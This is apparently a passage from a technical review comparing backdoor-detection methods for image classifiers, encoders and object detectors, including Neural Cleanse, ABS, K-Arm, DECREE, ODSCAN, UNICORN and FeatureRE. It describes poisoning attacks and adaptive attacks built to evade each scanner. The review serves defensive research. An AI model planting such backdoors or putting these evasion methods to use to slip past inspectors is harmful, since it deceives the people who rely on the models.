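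This makes one pair of models per setting a weak test. Suppose every search had a 40 per cent chance of ending at a feature of the target class, and that doing so always hid the backdoor. The search would then miss five or more of eight backdoors about 17 per cent of the time. For the six models with more than a hundred layers, the chance of at least five misses would be about 4 per cent. Bad luck is therefore not a very good explanation, but running the search from several random starts per model would have settled the matter. It would also have tested a simple remedy, keeping the smallest successful mask from all the runs.

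Trigger size may matter as well. On VGG19 models for CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse found every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4 per cent of the image, 40 per cent of those at 6 per cent, and none above that. They were presenting a rival method, so they had no incentive to tune Neural Cleanse carefully. In Wang and colleagues' four-layer digit model, the limit was 18 per cent. Qiu and colleagues used only one trigger size, 3.5 per cent, which is just inside the limit for VGG19. If the limit is slightly lower for ResNet101, the detector would go from success to complete failure even if the search changed little. Testing smaller triggers on the same networks would show whether depth makes the method fail altogether or only narrows the range of trigger sizes it can detect.

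### Stimulating single neurons

Liu and colleagues tried to keep the search away from wings and antlers by guiding it with information from inside the network. Their method, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), is named after the medical practice of applying current to part of a brain and observing the effect. It assumes that a backdoor leaves at least one neuron that can by itself push the network towards the target label.

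ABS needs only a few clean images, as few as one per class. It sets one neuron to a range of activation levels while holding the other neurons in the same layer at their normal values, and records the output for every class at each level. ABS treats the neuron as suspicious if raising its activation greatly increases the output for one class, regardless of the image. A benign neuron that responds to a strong feature, such as a wing, can behave the same way, so stimulation alone can't show that a neuron is compromised.

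For each of the most suspicious neurons, usually ten, ABS then tries to optimise an input pattern that activates it. It stamps the pattern on other clean images and measures how often the model predicts the suspected label. ABS reports a backdoor if this rate exceeds a threshold, which is 88 per cent in the published code. Neural Cleanse compares trigger sizes, whereas ABS tests how well the reconstructed trigger works, so it can find larger triggers. A variant of the search handles image filters, which change every pixel in a way that depends on the image.

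Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models of seven designs, including a 110-layer ResNet, and report detection rates above 90 per cent in most cases. They acknowledge that the method can fail if a backdoor needs several neurons to act together. Stimulating groups of neurons would need little new code, but there are far too many possible groups to try.

Qiu and colleagues found that ABS can miss ordinary backdoors. They poisoned 1.5, 11 or 50 per cent of the training images for VGG16 and ResNet18, and the attack success rate was above 99 per cent each time. ABS missed the backdoors at 1.5 and 11 per cent, giving those models scores close to those of clean models. The researchers suspect that heavy poisoning concentrates the backdoor in a few neurons, while lighter poisoning spreads it across the network. This is a serious weakness because attackers usually poison a few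 per cent of the data or less.

They also spread the backdoor deliberately by fine-tuning a clean model on half-poisoned data while keeping every weight within 0.01 of its original value. All four backdoors still worked more than 99.7 per cent of the time. The table gives the highest success rate of any trigger ABS reconstructed.

| Dataset | Network | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
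| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 58% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 21% | 22% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 33% | 31% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet18 | 9% | 10% |

Replacing VGG16 with ResNet18 lowered the score by 21 to 37 percentage points, while adding the backdoor changed it by no more than two. The networks' design is a more likely cause than the greater depth Qiu and colleagues suggest, because ResNet18 has only two more layers than VGG16. One possible explanation is that changing a neuron in a ResNet block has less influence on later layers because the block adds its input to the result, whereas a VGG layer passes on only its own output. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. The pattern also holds for clean models, so it reflects how the networks process images more than how they store backdoors.

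ABS can detect backdoors in ResNet18. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran ABS and Neural Cleanse on classifiers built on backdoored ResNet18 and ResNet34 networks. ABS detected every backdoor, and Neural Cleanse missed one, on ResNet34. The team includes some of the inventors of ABS. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, they used an attack that retrains the network directly to respond strongly to the trigger. How the attacker plants the backdoor seems to matter at least as much as the choice between these architectures.

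### How much of a network's capacity a backdoor uses

If a backdoor spreads over many neurons, a detector could examine whole layers instead of single neurons. The final report by Reese and colleagues includes simulations of this idea, which NIST researchers ran on tiny networks in a web browser. The networks classified points on a plane as blue or orange. The backdoor was a small region inside one colour's area where the training points were labelled as the other colour.

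Each network had six hidden layers of eight neurons. The researchers reduced a neuron's output to 1 if it was positive and 0 otherwise, which gives a layer 2⁸ = 256 possible states. They counted the states that the points of each class produced, then compared this with an ideal layer in which each class used its half of the 256 states equally often. For one class in one layer, the inefficiency is

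Σ q · log₂ q − log₂(2 / 256)

where q is the share of the class's points in a given state. A class that uses four states equally often has an inefficiency of −2 + 7 = 5 bits, and one that uses eight has an inefficiency of 4. The researchers expected the class containing the backdoor region to use more states, and so to become less inefficient.

For two backdoors of different sizes in the blue class, that class's inefficiency fell by more than 0.45 bits and the orange class's rose by more than 0.70 bits. Making the backdoor region 2.25 times as large made these changes about 2.3 times as large. But retraining the same network from new random starts gave a standard deviation of up to about 0.46 bits, so the smallest of the changes could be due to chance. On a harder task, with the two colours arranged in spirals, the changes were much smaller and did not clearly point to one class.

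The measure also depends heavily on the architecture. Adding a ninth neuron to a layer doubles the number of possible states, which adds one bit to the inefficiency if the class still uses the same number of states. That is more than the smallest changes the backdoors caused. An inspector would need a clean network of exactly the same design for comparison, and doesn't have one. The researchers kept the layer sizes fixed when they compared clean and backdoored networks, so the simulations do not show whether a backdoor is harder to detect in a larger network.

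A follow-up applied the idea to full-sized traffic-sign models. Measuring one ResNet101 model at 286 points with 2,500 images took 24 minutes and up to 141 gigabytes of memory. Among four such models, the three with backdoors had some levels of state use in their early layers that the clean one lacked. Because there was only one clean model, this may be an ordinary difference between training runs.

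### Vision transformers

Convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. With patches of that size, a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 tokens. In each block of the network, an operation called attention moves information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. The block adds the result of each step to the token's existing values. One extra token collects information from the whole image, and the network bases its prediction on that token.

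In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied how vision transformers represent a trigger internally. They took backdoored 12-block models from a public collection, covering three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) and seven kinds of attack. They ran each model on pairs of images, one clean and one with the trigger, and recorded the activations after each block. For each block, they subtracted the clean activations from the triggered ones and averaged the differences over all pairs. They call the resulting vector the backdoor direction.

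They then tested whether this direction causes the behaviour. In the 33 models whose backdoor worked at least 90 per cent of the time, adding the vector to the activations of clean images sent 93.7 per cent of them to the target label on average, almost as many as the real trigger. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct answer for 53.8 per cent. Both figures are for changing all the tokens at once. Changing only the extra token reduced the averages to 67.6 and 21.3 per cent.

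A second test removed the direction from the weights. If r is the direction scaled to length one, each weight matrix W that feeds into the tokens becomes

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

This stops the network from writing anything along r. For example, if r = (0.6, 0.8) and the output is (3, 1), the part along r has length 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 times r leaves (1.44, −1.08), which is at right angles to r. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 6.7 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 per cent. The exception was an attack on CIFAR-100 that blends a faint picture into the whole image.

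Karayalçin and colleagues needed the trigger to compute the direction, so none of this is trigger reconstruction. It does suggest that a search inside a transformer could aim for a direction, and that ABS is a poor fit because it stimulates one neuron at a time, while a direction can combine many. If the direction were spread evenly over the 768 numbers in a token of this model, each number would account for less than 4 per cent of its length, and stimulating one at a time would have little effect. Karayalçin and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that reconstruct triggers from a set of backdoor neurons, since a transformer's features need not line up with individual neurons.

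The location of the trigger information also depends on the attack. With fixed patterns such as a patch, changing all tokens worked from the earliest blocks, where the network still holds the parts of the trigger separately. The extra token usually acquired the information later, within two or three blocks. For an attack whose trigger varies from image to image, this happened around the fifth or sixth block on all three datasets. Searching for the direction at one fixed depth would therefore work better for some triggers than for others.

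#### Comparisons with convolutional networks

It is still unclear whether reconstruction works worse on transformers, because nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of network under the same conditions. *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) reports that Neural Cleanse failed on a vision transformer, but the paper presents a new attack, whose unusual trigger may have caused the failure.

Most of the other evidence concerns methods for removing backdoors. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) compares many of them on an 18-layer ResNet and on ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer. Many did worse on the transformer, though careful adaptation might help them, according to the paper. In *SoK* (2025), many defences did worst with ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, but one defence did best with the same architecture on ImageNet. A simple ranking of architectures is therefore unlikely to hold across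 datasets.

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks, so it is a good basis for a fairer test. But its main maps of attacks against defences show results for only one network, an 18-layer ResNet.

Differences in backdoor strength also complicate comparisons between architectures. According to *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), poisoning 1 per cent of the training images failed to implant a patch backdoor in two small vision transformers, and the attack needed 10 per cent. Karayalçin and colleagues likewise found that, at 1 per cent poisoning, the attack success rate on some of their larger transformers was only 40 to 70 per cent. If an experiment uses the same poisoning rate for every architecture, a detector may seem to miss backdoors that were barely implanted. However, raising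 the rate for the transformers alone may make their backdoors easier to find.

Training also differs, since attackers in these studies often fine-tune a clean pretrained transformer, whereas many of the convolutional models learn the backdoor from scratch. To compare the architectures fairly, a study would need to train both kinds of network in the same way, match them on attack success rate instead of poisoning rate, use the same images and trigger, and tune λ separately for each. It would also need enough models to estimate an AUC, and one pair per architecture is too few.

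### Encoders without classes

Some networks, such as image encoders, have no classes to scan. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures get similar embeddings. Developers download encoders and build their own classifiers on top. CLIP, from OpenAI, also has a text encoder that gives captions embeddings in the same space, so it can label a picture by finding the caption with the closest embedding. An attacker can plant a trigger that moves any picture's embedding close to that of a chosen target, such as a photograph of a truck.

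Neural Cleanse can be used to scan a classifier built on the encoder, but this works only if the classifier has a class for the attacker's target. Feng and colleagues tried it with an encoder whose target was a picture of the digit one. A digit classifier built on this encoder had an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the threshold. Classifiers for traffic signs and everyday objects, built on the same encoder, scored 1.49 and 1.23, too low to be flagged. ABS also flagged only the digit classifier.

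Their own method, DECREE, needs no target. It works because a trigger makes the embeddings of unrelated pictures nearly identical. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In one backdoored encoder, adding the trigger to pictures raised their average similarity from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

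DECREE therefore searches for the smallest mask that makes all stamped pictures look alike to the encoder:

minimise ‖m‖₁, subject to an average similarity of more than 0.99

The mask and pattern work as in Neural Cleanse. The score is the norm of the recovered trigger divided by the largest norm possible for an input of that size. A score below 0.1 counts as a backdoor, and there are no other classes to compare it with. Dividing by the largest possible norm allows the same threshold for small and large images.

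Feng and colleagues tested 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, all ResNets. They planted three targets in each group. The last row used captions as targets and the other rows used pictures.

| Training data | Image size | Network | Parameters | Clean encoders flagged | Backdoored encoders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | ResNet18 | 11.2 million | 2 of 30 | 0 of 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | ResNet34 | 21.3 million | 0 of 30 | 0 of 90 |
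| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | ResNet50 | 23.5 million | 0 of 15 | 0 of 45 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 |
| CLIP, picture as target | 224 × 224 | ResNet50 | 38.3 million | 0 of 12 | 0 of 36 |
| CLIP, caption as target | 224 × 224 | ResNet50 | 38.3 million | 0 of 12 | 3 of 36 |

The first three rows come close to the depth comparison that Qiu and colleagues did not make, because they use one family of networks, the same images and the same kind of trigger. DECREE missed nothing at 18, 34 or 50 layers, so depth in this range does not prevent trigger reconstruction in general. However, 50 layers is only half the depth of ResNet101, and DECREE minimises a different quantity from Neural Cleanse. The three misses all involved captions containing the word "one". Feng and colleagues point out that a caption target has many possible wordings, so the embeddings of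 triggered pictures cluster less tightly.

The larger encoders were not necessarily a harder test. The planted square was 10 by 10 pixels on the small images and 24 by 24 on the large ones, so its share of the image fell from 9.8 to 1.1 per cent, which favours a method that flags small shares. Feng and colleagues also discarded weak backdoors. For picture targets, they kept only encoders whose trigger worked at least 99 per cent of the time in a classifier for the attacker's task.

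The recovered triggers were good enough for detection but did not closely match the planted ones. They clustered towards the corner that held the real square, while those from clean encoders were scattered over the image. When Feng and colleagues varied the planted square on CIFAR-10 from 2.4 to 19.1 per cent of the image, the share covered by the recovered trigger rose only from 1.2 to 4.9 per cent. Colour also affected the score, which was about 0.08 for green and purple squares, close to the limit of 0.1, and 0.04 for white ones.

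DECREE can miss triggers that are not patches. It scored an attack with a pattern spread over the whole image at about 0.23 and classified the encoder as clean. An attacker who knows the method can also train the encoder to keep triggered pictures apart. This raised the score to 0.14 but lowered the attack's success rate from 99.7 to 69.9 per cent.

*InverTune* (2025) addresses the first of these problems for CLIP. It also optimises a mask and a pattern in the embedding space, typically for a few hundred steps, and uses the result to repair the model. The paper claims that this can reconstruct scattered triggers and even transformations of the entire image. The first claim is plausible, but the second can hold only for some transformations, because a mask and a fixed pattern can tint an image or blend another one into it but can't move its pixels, so they can't reproduce a trigger that warps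 the image.

Feng and colleagues did not test transformer encoders, which CLIP also offers, so their results do not show whether DECREE works on them. Because DECREE does not use classes, it needed only one search per ResNet encoder and finished in 16 to 20 seconds, whereas Neural Cleanse took about 5 minutes to scan a ten-class classifier built on ResNet18 and 10 minutes for one built on ResNet34.

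## How does the cost of a scan grow with the number of classes and outputs?

The time for a full scan of a classifier is

time = searches × steps per search × images per step × time per image

The last factor covers a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which computes how each pixel affects the loss. The two passes take roughly the same time when the weights are fixed. Larger images and deeper networks slow both passes down. The number of classes mainly determines how many searches the scan needs.

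Neural Cleanse runs one search for each target class, so N classes need N searches. The standard search requires a trigger to move 99 per cent of the other classes' images to the target label. A source-specific trigger, which works only on images of one class, such as stop signs, would move only a ninth of them in a model with ten equally common classes. Finding such triggers therefore requires a separate search for every pair of source and target classes. That makes N(N − 1) searches, or 90 for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. A trigger with several source classes adds no searches, because it also works on each of those classes separately.

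*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports how long Neural Cleanse took on ImageNet models with a thousand classes. Running one search per target label took 221,000 seconds per model on a single GPU, or about 221 seconds per search. The table applies the 221-second figure to other numbers of classes.

| Classes | Searches, one per target | Time | Searches, one per pair | Time |
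|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 minutes | 2 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 37 minutes | 90 | 5.5 hours |
| 43 | 43 | 2.6 hours | 1,806 | 4.6 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 61 hours | 999,000 | 7 years |

The times for pairs are rough, since a search on images of one class may need fewer images or steps. But even at a tenth of the time per search, a thousand classes would take more than eight months. The searches are independent, so a hundred GPUs could finish the seven-year scan in 26 days, although the total computation would be the same. Shen and colleagues write that Neural Cleanse could not finish the pair search on ImageNet, and they put the time at two weeks per model. Two weeks would allow only 1.2 seconds per pair, so they presumably stopped the search at that point.

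Searching every pair would also raise more false alarms. If the mask norms followed a normal distribution, there would be about 23,000 false alarms among the 999,000 pairs of a clean model.

### Concentrating on promising labels

Neural Cleanse's shortcut runs every search for about ten steps and then continues only with the labels that have the smallest masks. The ranking at that point is unreliable. In one 14-class model from IARPA's competition, the shortcut kept five labels and discarded the real target.

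Shen and colleagues instead let the choice of labels change during the scan. Their method, K-Arm, treats each search as an arm in a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides a limited number of plays between trying unfamiliar slot machines (the arms) and returning to the best one so far. A model with N classes has N arms for triggers that work on every class and N(N − 1) for source-specific triggers, or N² in total.

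In each round, K-Arm works on one arm until it finds a smaller mask that still moves at least 99 per cent of the images, or gives up after ten passes through them. Every arm gets two rounds to start with. After that, K-Arm picks an arm at random with probability 0.3, and otherwise takes the one with the highest score:

A = (‖m₁‖ − ‖m‖) / t + 100,000 / ‖m‖

Here m₁ is the first mask that worked for this arm, m is the current mask, and t is the time spent on the arm so far. The first term measures how fast the mask has shrunk and the second rewards a small mask. (The paper prints the first term with the opposite sign, which would penalise fast shrinking and contradicts its own explanation.)

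Suppose one label's mask has shrunk from 3,000 to 1,000 in 50 seconds, while another's has shrunk from 900 to 850 in the same time. The first label scores 40 + 100 = 140 and the second about 1 + 118 = 119, so K-Arm continues with the first even though its mask is still larger. As the masks get smaller, the second term makes up most of the score.

K-Arm stops when it finds a small enough mask or runs out of time. It reports a backdoor if the smallest mask's norm is below a fixed limit, which was 300 for the competition models and 350 for ImageNet. This limit has to be reset for images of a different size.

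Two starting rounds for each of a million arms would still take far too long. K-Arm therefore has an optional pre-screening step that runs clean images through the model and uses the raw scores for each class to rule out labels. It keeps a target label only if its score is in the top quarter for at least 65 per cent of the images. For a pair of source and target classes, the target's score must be in the top quarter for 90 per cent of the source class's images. Shen and colleagues reason that poisoning attaches the target label to images of other classes, so the model also learns to associate the label with those images' ordinary features. On ImageNet, pre-screening reduced a thousand candidate labels to 20 using only forward passes.

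They compared the methods on seven clean ImageNet models and seven with the Trojan Attack, whose triggers work on every class:

| Method | Seconds per model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 221,000 | 71% | 0.82 |
| Neural Cleanse with its shortcut | 43,000 | 64% | 0.74 |
| ABS | 4,900 | 100% | 1.00 |
| K-Arm | 19,000 | 88% | 0.92 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 224 | 100% | 1.00 |

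The bandit rule made the scan about 12 times faster than Neural Cleanse, and pre-screening made it another 85 times faster. Fourteen models are too few to establish perfect accuracy, and all seven backdoored ones had the same network design and the same type of attack. Newer GPUs would shorten all these times without changing the number of searches.

According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. The reduction depends heavily on the number of classes. In Shen and colleagues' timings, K-Arm took 56 per cent less time than Neural Cleanse on competition models with five classes, and 99.9 per cent less on ImageNet with pre-screening.

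The partial search was more accurate than the exhaustive one, according to Shen and colleagues, because Neural Cleanse keeps shrinking the masks of clean labels until some of them become small natural triggers. For source-specific triggers, K-Arm also searches in the opposite direction. If two traffic signs look alike, a small patch can usually turn either into the other, whereas a planted trigger normally works in one direction only. In three competition rounds, this check raised accuracy from 75–80 per cent to about 90 per cent and roughly doubled the scanning time.

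### How K-Arm misses the right label

Shen and colleagues tracked K-Arm's scans of 100 backdoored models from each of four competition rounds. After each scan's two starting rounds, the real target label had the smallest mask in 60 to 70 per cent of the models. By the end of the scan, this had risen to about 90 per cent. In the rest, K-Arm may still flag the model if another label's smaller mask is under the limit, but it will identify the wrong target label.

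The random picks give a label with a slow start another chance, but they help less as the number of arms grows. Over 100 rounds, a given arm has a 78 per cent chance of at least one random pick when there are 20 arms, but a 3 per cent chance when there are 1,000. Pre-screening improves these odds by removing arms, but if it removes the right label, K-Arm never returns to it.

An attacker can exploit this by training the model to give the target label a low score on clean images. When Shen and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell to 70 per cent, but the model's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80 to 71 per cent. A stronger version of the attack reduced detection accuracy to 40 per cent and accuracy on clean images to 66 per cent. A buyer who knows what accuracy to expect on clean images would probably notice the drop.

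### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. SSD, a common design, considers 8,732 candidate boxes in a 300 by 300 image. It then discards low-confidence boxes and near-duplicates, which leaves about eight per image on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 classes. A backdoor can make the detector mislabel an object, miss it, detect an object that isn't there, or put a box in the wrong place.

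The inspector therefore has to consider where the attacker puts the trigger and which box it affects, as well as the target label. A 300 by 300 image contains about two billion possible rectangles. If the trigger and the affected box could each be any of these, 80 target classes would give about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations. Cheng, Shen and colleagues report in *ODSCAN* that Neural Cleanse and two similar scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in the first of IARPA's two object-detection rounds, where the limit was ten minutes.

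ODSCAN avoids most of these combinations. It assumes that a trigger must be close to the object it affects, so it tries only positions on or around existing objects. For the affected box, it uses the detector's own candidates instead of every possible rectangle. In a check on one SSD model, most of 100 random boxes overlapped well with at least one candidate. ODSCAN also treats the background as a class, so an object disappears when its label changes to background, and a box that moves is a disappearance in one place and an appearance in another. Every attack then becomes a change of label, which a search can optimise with the usual classification loss. ODSCAN applies this loss to the candidate boxes before the detector discards any, because gradients cannot pass through the discarding step.

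To choose which class pairs to scan, ODSCAN pastes random patches on or near objects of each class and records the average score for every other class. It keeps the five pairs of source and target classes with the highest scores. The random patches don't activate the backdoor, but they can still raise the target class's score because poisoning tends to leave the source class close to the target class. One forward pass gives the scores for all target classes, so this step doesn't need a separate search for each pair.

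**Choosing boxes.** For each remaining pair, ODSCAN first optimises a trigger against all the boxes that overlap the source object. Most of these boxes will never change, but their gradients outweigh those of the few that can. After this warm-up, ODSCAN multiplies each box's loss by the model's current confidence that the box contains the target class. A box with a confidence of 0.2 then has 2,000 times the weight of one with 0.0001. In an example with one SSD model, the loss fell only slightly during 20 epochs of warm-up and then dropped sharply in the next 10. This example was easier than a real scan because the search already had the trigger's true position and shape.

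**Limiting the shape.** Some attackers train the model to ignore patterns that only resemble the trigger. An ordinary mask often produces scattered pixels, which would not work on such a model. ODSCAN restricts the trigger to a square between 5 and 10 per cent of the image's width, then multiplies the ordinary mask by a second one with four adjustable straight edges. Eight numbers set the position of these edges, which can form a triangle, a rectangle or various other polygons. A sharp edge would give gradient descent nothing to follow, so each edge uses the formula

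tanh(γv) / 2 + 0.5

where v is positive on the inner side of the line and negative on the outer side. With γ at 10, v = 0.1 gives a mask value of 0.88 and v = −0.1 gives 0.12. The search can therefore move an edge gradually.

ODSCAN reports a backdoor if the finished trigger works on at least 60 per cent of images and the detector's confidence in the target class is at least 0.8. It includes the confidence condition because natural patches can succeed more than half the time on clean detectors, though usually with lower confidence.

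Cheng and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.94 for ODSCAN and 0.61, little better than guessing, for scanners adapted from image classification. They say they evaluated 594 models, but the percentages in the main comparison correspond to 265. In that comparison, ODSCAN missed 6 of the 129 backdoored models and flagged 8 of the 136 clean ones. In IARPA's second object-detection round, ODSCAN took about seven minutes per model and had an AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the next best entry.

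#### Triggers that affect the whole scene

ODSCAN did much worse in a later comparison. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, tested it on 288 detectors, of which 216 had backdoors that affect every object in the image. One attack gave all objects the same wrong label, another made them all disappear, and a third filled the image with detections of objects that weren't there. ODSCAN classified all 288 detectors as clean.

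Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to ODSCAN's shortcuts, which assume a local trigger and a specific pair of source and target classes. That explanation makes sense for the attack that creates arbitrary objects, since it has no target class. It is less convincing for the attack that gives every object the same label, because any source class then forms a valid pair with the target. Cheng and colleagues had tested ODSCAN on that attack, using synthetic street scenes, and caught 29 of 30 backdoored models without a false alarm.

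The difference may come partly from the triggers and settings. Wang, Zhao and colleagues say that ODSCAN looks only for patches of a single colour and fails on patterns such as a chessboard. Cheng and colleagues describe a search over the whole pattern and report recovering a trigger that looked like a traffic sign, although they told ODSCAN the target class in that test. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also used ODSCAN's original settings on different datasets, and they were promoting a competing method. Even so, a scanner that reports every model in a new collection as clean needs retuning before use.

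The competing method, DistScan, measures each class's share of the candidate boxes for clean images and compares it with that class's frequency in the training data. A large difference suggests a backdoor. This takes only forward passes, on 200 cropped images for a two-stage detector with 20 classes and 800 for one with 80, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. Average accuracy was 97 per cent, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues chose the decision threshold that gave the best accuracy on the test models, which inflates the result. An inspector also needs to know the class frequencies in the training data, and DistScan does not reconstruct a trigger to examine or use for a repair.

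### Too few classes

A two-class model is cheap to scan, but Neural Cleanse never flags one, because the anomaly index is the same whatever the two mask norms are. In the proof by Qiu and colleagues, norms a and b, with a smaller than b, both lie (b − a)/2 from their median. The median absolute deviation is therefore also (b − a)/2, which cancels out:

((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 × (b − a)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

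Searching by source and target pair doesn't help, because a two-class model has only two pairs and they lead to the same two searches.

With three classes the index can exceed 2, but it depends too much on the clean classes. Norms of 20, 80 and 85 give an index of 8.1, while 20, 80 and 110 give only 1.3, although the suspicious mask has the same norm in both. A clean model with norms of 80, 100 and 105 would score 2.7 and be wrongly flagged as backdoored.

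Detectors that judge each trigger separately avoid this problem. K-Arm's fixed limit on mask size and ABS's minimum success rate both work with any number of classes. However, the inspector has to set these thresholds in advance, which normally requires similar models already known to be clean or backdoored.

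## Which changes to the method help with larger images and harder triggers?

K-Arm shortens the scan, but each search for a mask and a pattern still works as it does in Neural Cleanse. Several later methods change the search itself by penalising implausible masks, applying the trigger differently, or restricting the patterns the search can return. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from small images.

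### Penalties on the mask's shape

TABOR (2020) keeps the mask and pattern but penalizes triggers that look implausible, such as masks that are too large or scattered over the image. The L1 norm alone doesn't measure scatter, since a 4 by 4 square and sixteen isolated pixels both have a norm of 16. A common way to tell them apart is to add up the absolute differences between neighbouring mask values, which counts the edges between covered and uncovered pixels. Away from the image's border, the square has 16 such edges and the isolated pixels have 64.

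Adding a second penalty makes the tuning problem on large images worse. If a square trigger grows from 4 by 4 to 28 by 28 pixels, its norm rises 49-fold, but the number of pixel edges along its boundary rises only sevenfold, from 16 to 112. The penalties on the norm and on the edges therefore need different corrections.

*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) compared TABOR with Neural Cleanse on 20 clean and 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers. TABOR detected all 20 backdoors but also flagged 3 clean models, while Neural Cleanse detected 19 and flagged 1 clean model. The researchers were promoting their own method and used small images, but their results don't suggest that TABOR's extra penalties help much with ordinary patches. TABOR may also miss irregular triggers because it favours simple shapes, according to the supplement to *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues,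 2025).

### Triggers that are not patches

A fixed mask and pattern cannot reproduce a warp or most image filters. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) describes FeatureRE, which instead searches for internal activations that triggered images share. A warp changes each photograph differently, but the network must still detect it, so some activations should take nearly the same values whenever the warp is present.

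FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part, A, turns an image into features, and the second part, B, turns the features into a prediction. A small image-to-image network, F, takes the place of the pixel mask and pattern. The search adjusts F and a mask m over the features to minimise

loss(B((1 − m) · a + m · t), target label)

where a stands for the features of a clean image and t for the average features of the images that F has altered. Suppose a clean image has the features (2, 1, 0, 3), the mask selects the third, and t is 9 there. The features become (2, 1, 9, 3). If the model then predicts the target label whatever the other three values are, the search has found a likely backdoor. F may change the image only slightly, the selected features must vary little from one altered image to the next, and the mask may cover at most 5 per cent of the features.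 FeatureRE flags a label if the altered features lead to it more than 80 per cent of the time.

UNICORN, by the same team, keeps a mask and a pattern but applies them to a learned representation of the image:

x′ = Q((1 − m) · P(x) + m · p)

The network P converts the image into the new representation and the network Q converts it back, so Q(P(x)) must stay close to x. If P and Q leave the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. A filter that gives every photograph the same yellow tint changes every pixel, but if P separated colour from brightness, the filter would replace only the colour part. UNICORN also limits the mask to 10 per cent of the representation, requires the stamped image to look like the original, and constrains internal features in a similar way to FeatureRE.

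The team tested both methods on ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each kind of trigger. The table gives detection accuracy, and guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Method | Patch | Colour filter | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 95% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| K-Arm | 100% | 50% | 72.5% |
| TABOR | 92.5% | 55% | 50% |
| FeatureRE | 97.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
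| UNICORN | 95% | 97.5% | 92.5% |

The new methods greatly improved results on filters and warps, but not on patches, where K-Arm was already perfect. Neither half of UNICORN is enough alone. On another network, EfficientNet-B0, removing the constraint on internal features reduced the average success rate of UNICORN's triggers from 94 to 65 per cent. Adding that constraint to Neural Cleanse raised its success rate on a filter only from 64 to 70 per cent. UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse, and both new methods need about ten clean images per class.

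#### What the headline figures measure

FeatureRE averaged 93 per cent detection accuracy over six experiments, all with 32 by 32 pixel images. For 224 by 224 pixel images, the team tested only five clean and five backdoored models, trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The attack hides a different faint pattern in each image. FeatureRE detected four of the five backdoors and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but a method with 70 per cent accuracy would get at least nine of the ten models right in about 15 per cent of such tests.

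UNICORN's reconstructed triggers had an average attack success rate of 95.6 per cent on unseen test images, across eight attacks and nine network designs. This average includes no clean models, so a method that found a strong natural trigger every time would score just as well. UNICORN's figure cannot be compared with FeatureRE's 93 per cent.

UNICORN's search could still find effective triggers on ImageNet. On VGG16, the triggers' success rate averaged 97.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 97.0 per cent on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On ResNet18, the averages were 98.3 and 97.2 per cent. The lowest ImageNet average, 92.4 per cent, was for the much deeper DenseNet169, which Wang, Mei and colleagues did not test on CIFAR-10. The team reports detection accuracy only for CIFAR-10 and ResNet18, so it is unknown whether the ImageNet triggers would separate backdoored models from clean ones.

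The detection rule flags a label when the trigger reconstructed for that label works on more than 90 per cent of images. Two of the 24 success rates on ImageNet, both for DenseNet169, are below that threshold, as are three of the 64 on CIFAR-10.

The team measured fidelity on EfficientNet-B0 as the cosine similarity between the internal activations that the real and reconstructed triggers produced. It was 0.88 for the patch, 0.80 for the warp and 0.72 for a filter. The reconstructed filter was less faithful than the reconstructed warp but worked more often (92 per cent of the time, compared with 86).

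An attacker who knows about FeatureRE can train the network to mix the trigger's features with ordinary ones. This lowered FeatureRE's detection accuracy to 65 per cent, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on clean images from 94 to 87 per cent, which a buyer might notice.

The team tested neither method on a vision transformer. Both methods use masks that select individual features, which may not suit transformers if Karayalçin and colleagues are right that a transformer represents a trigger as a direction across many features.

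### Adding noise to the classifier's input
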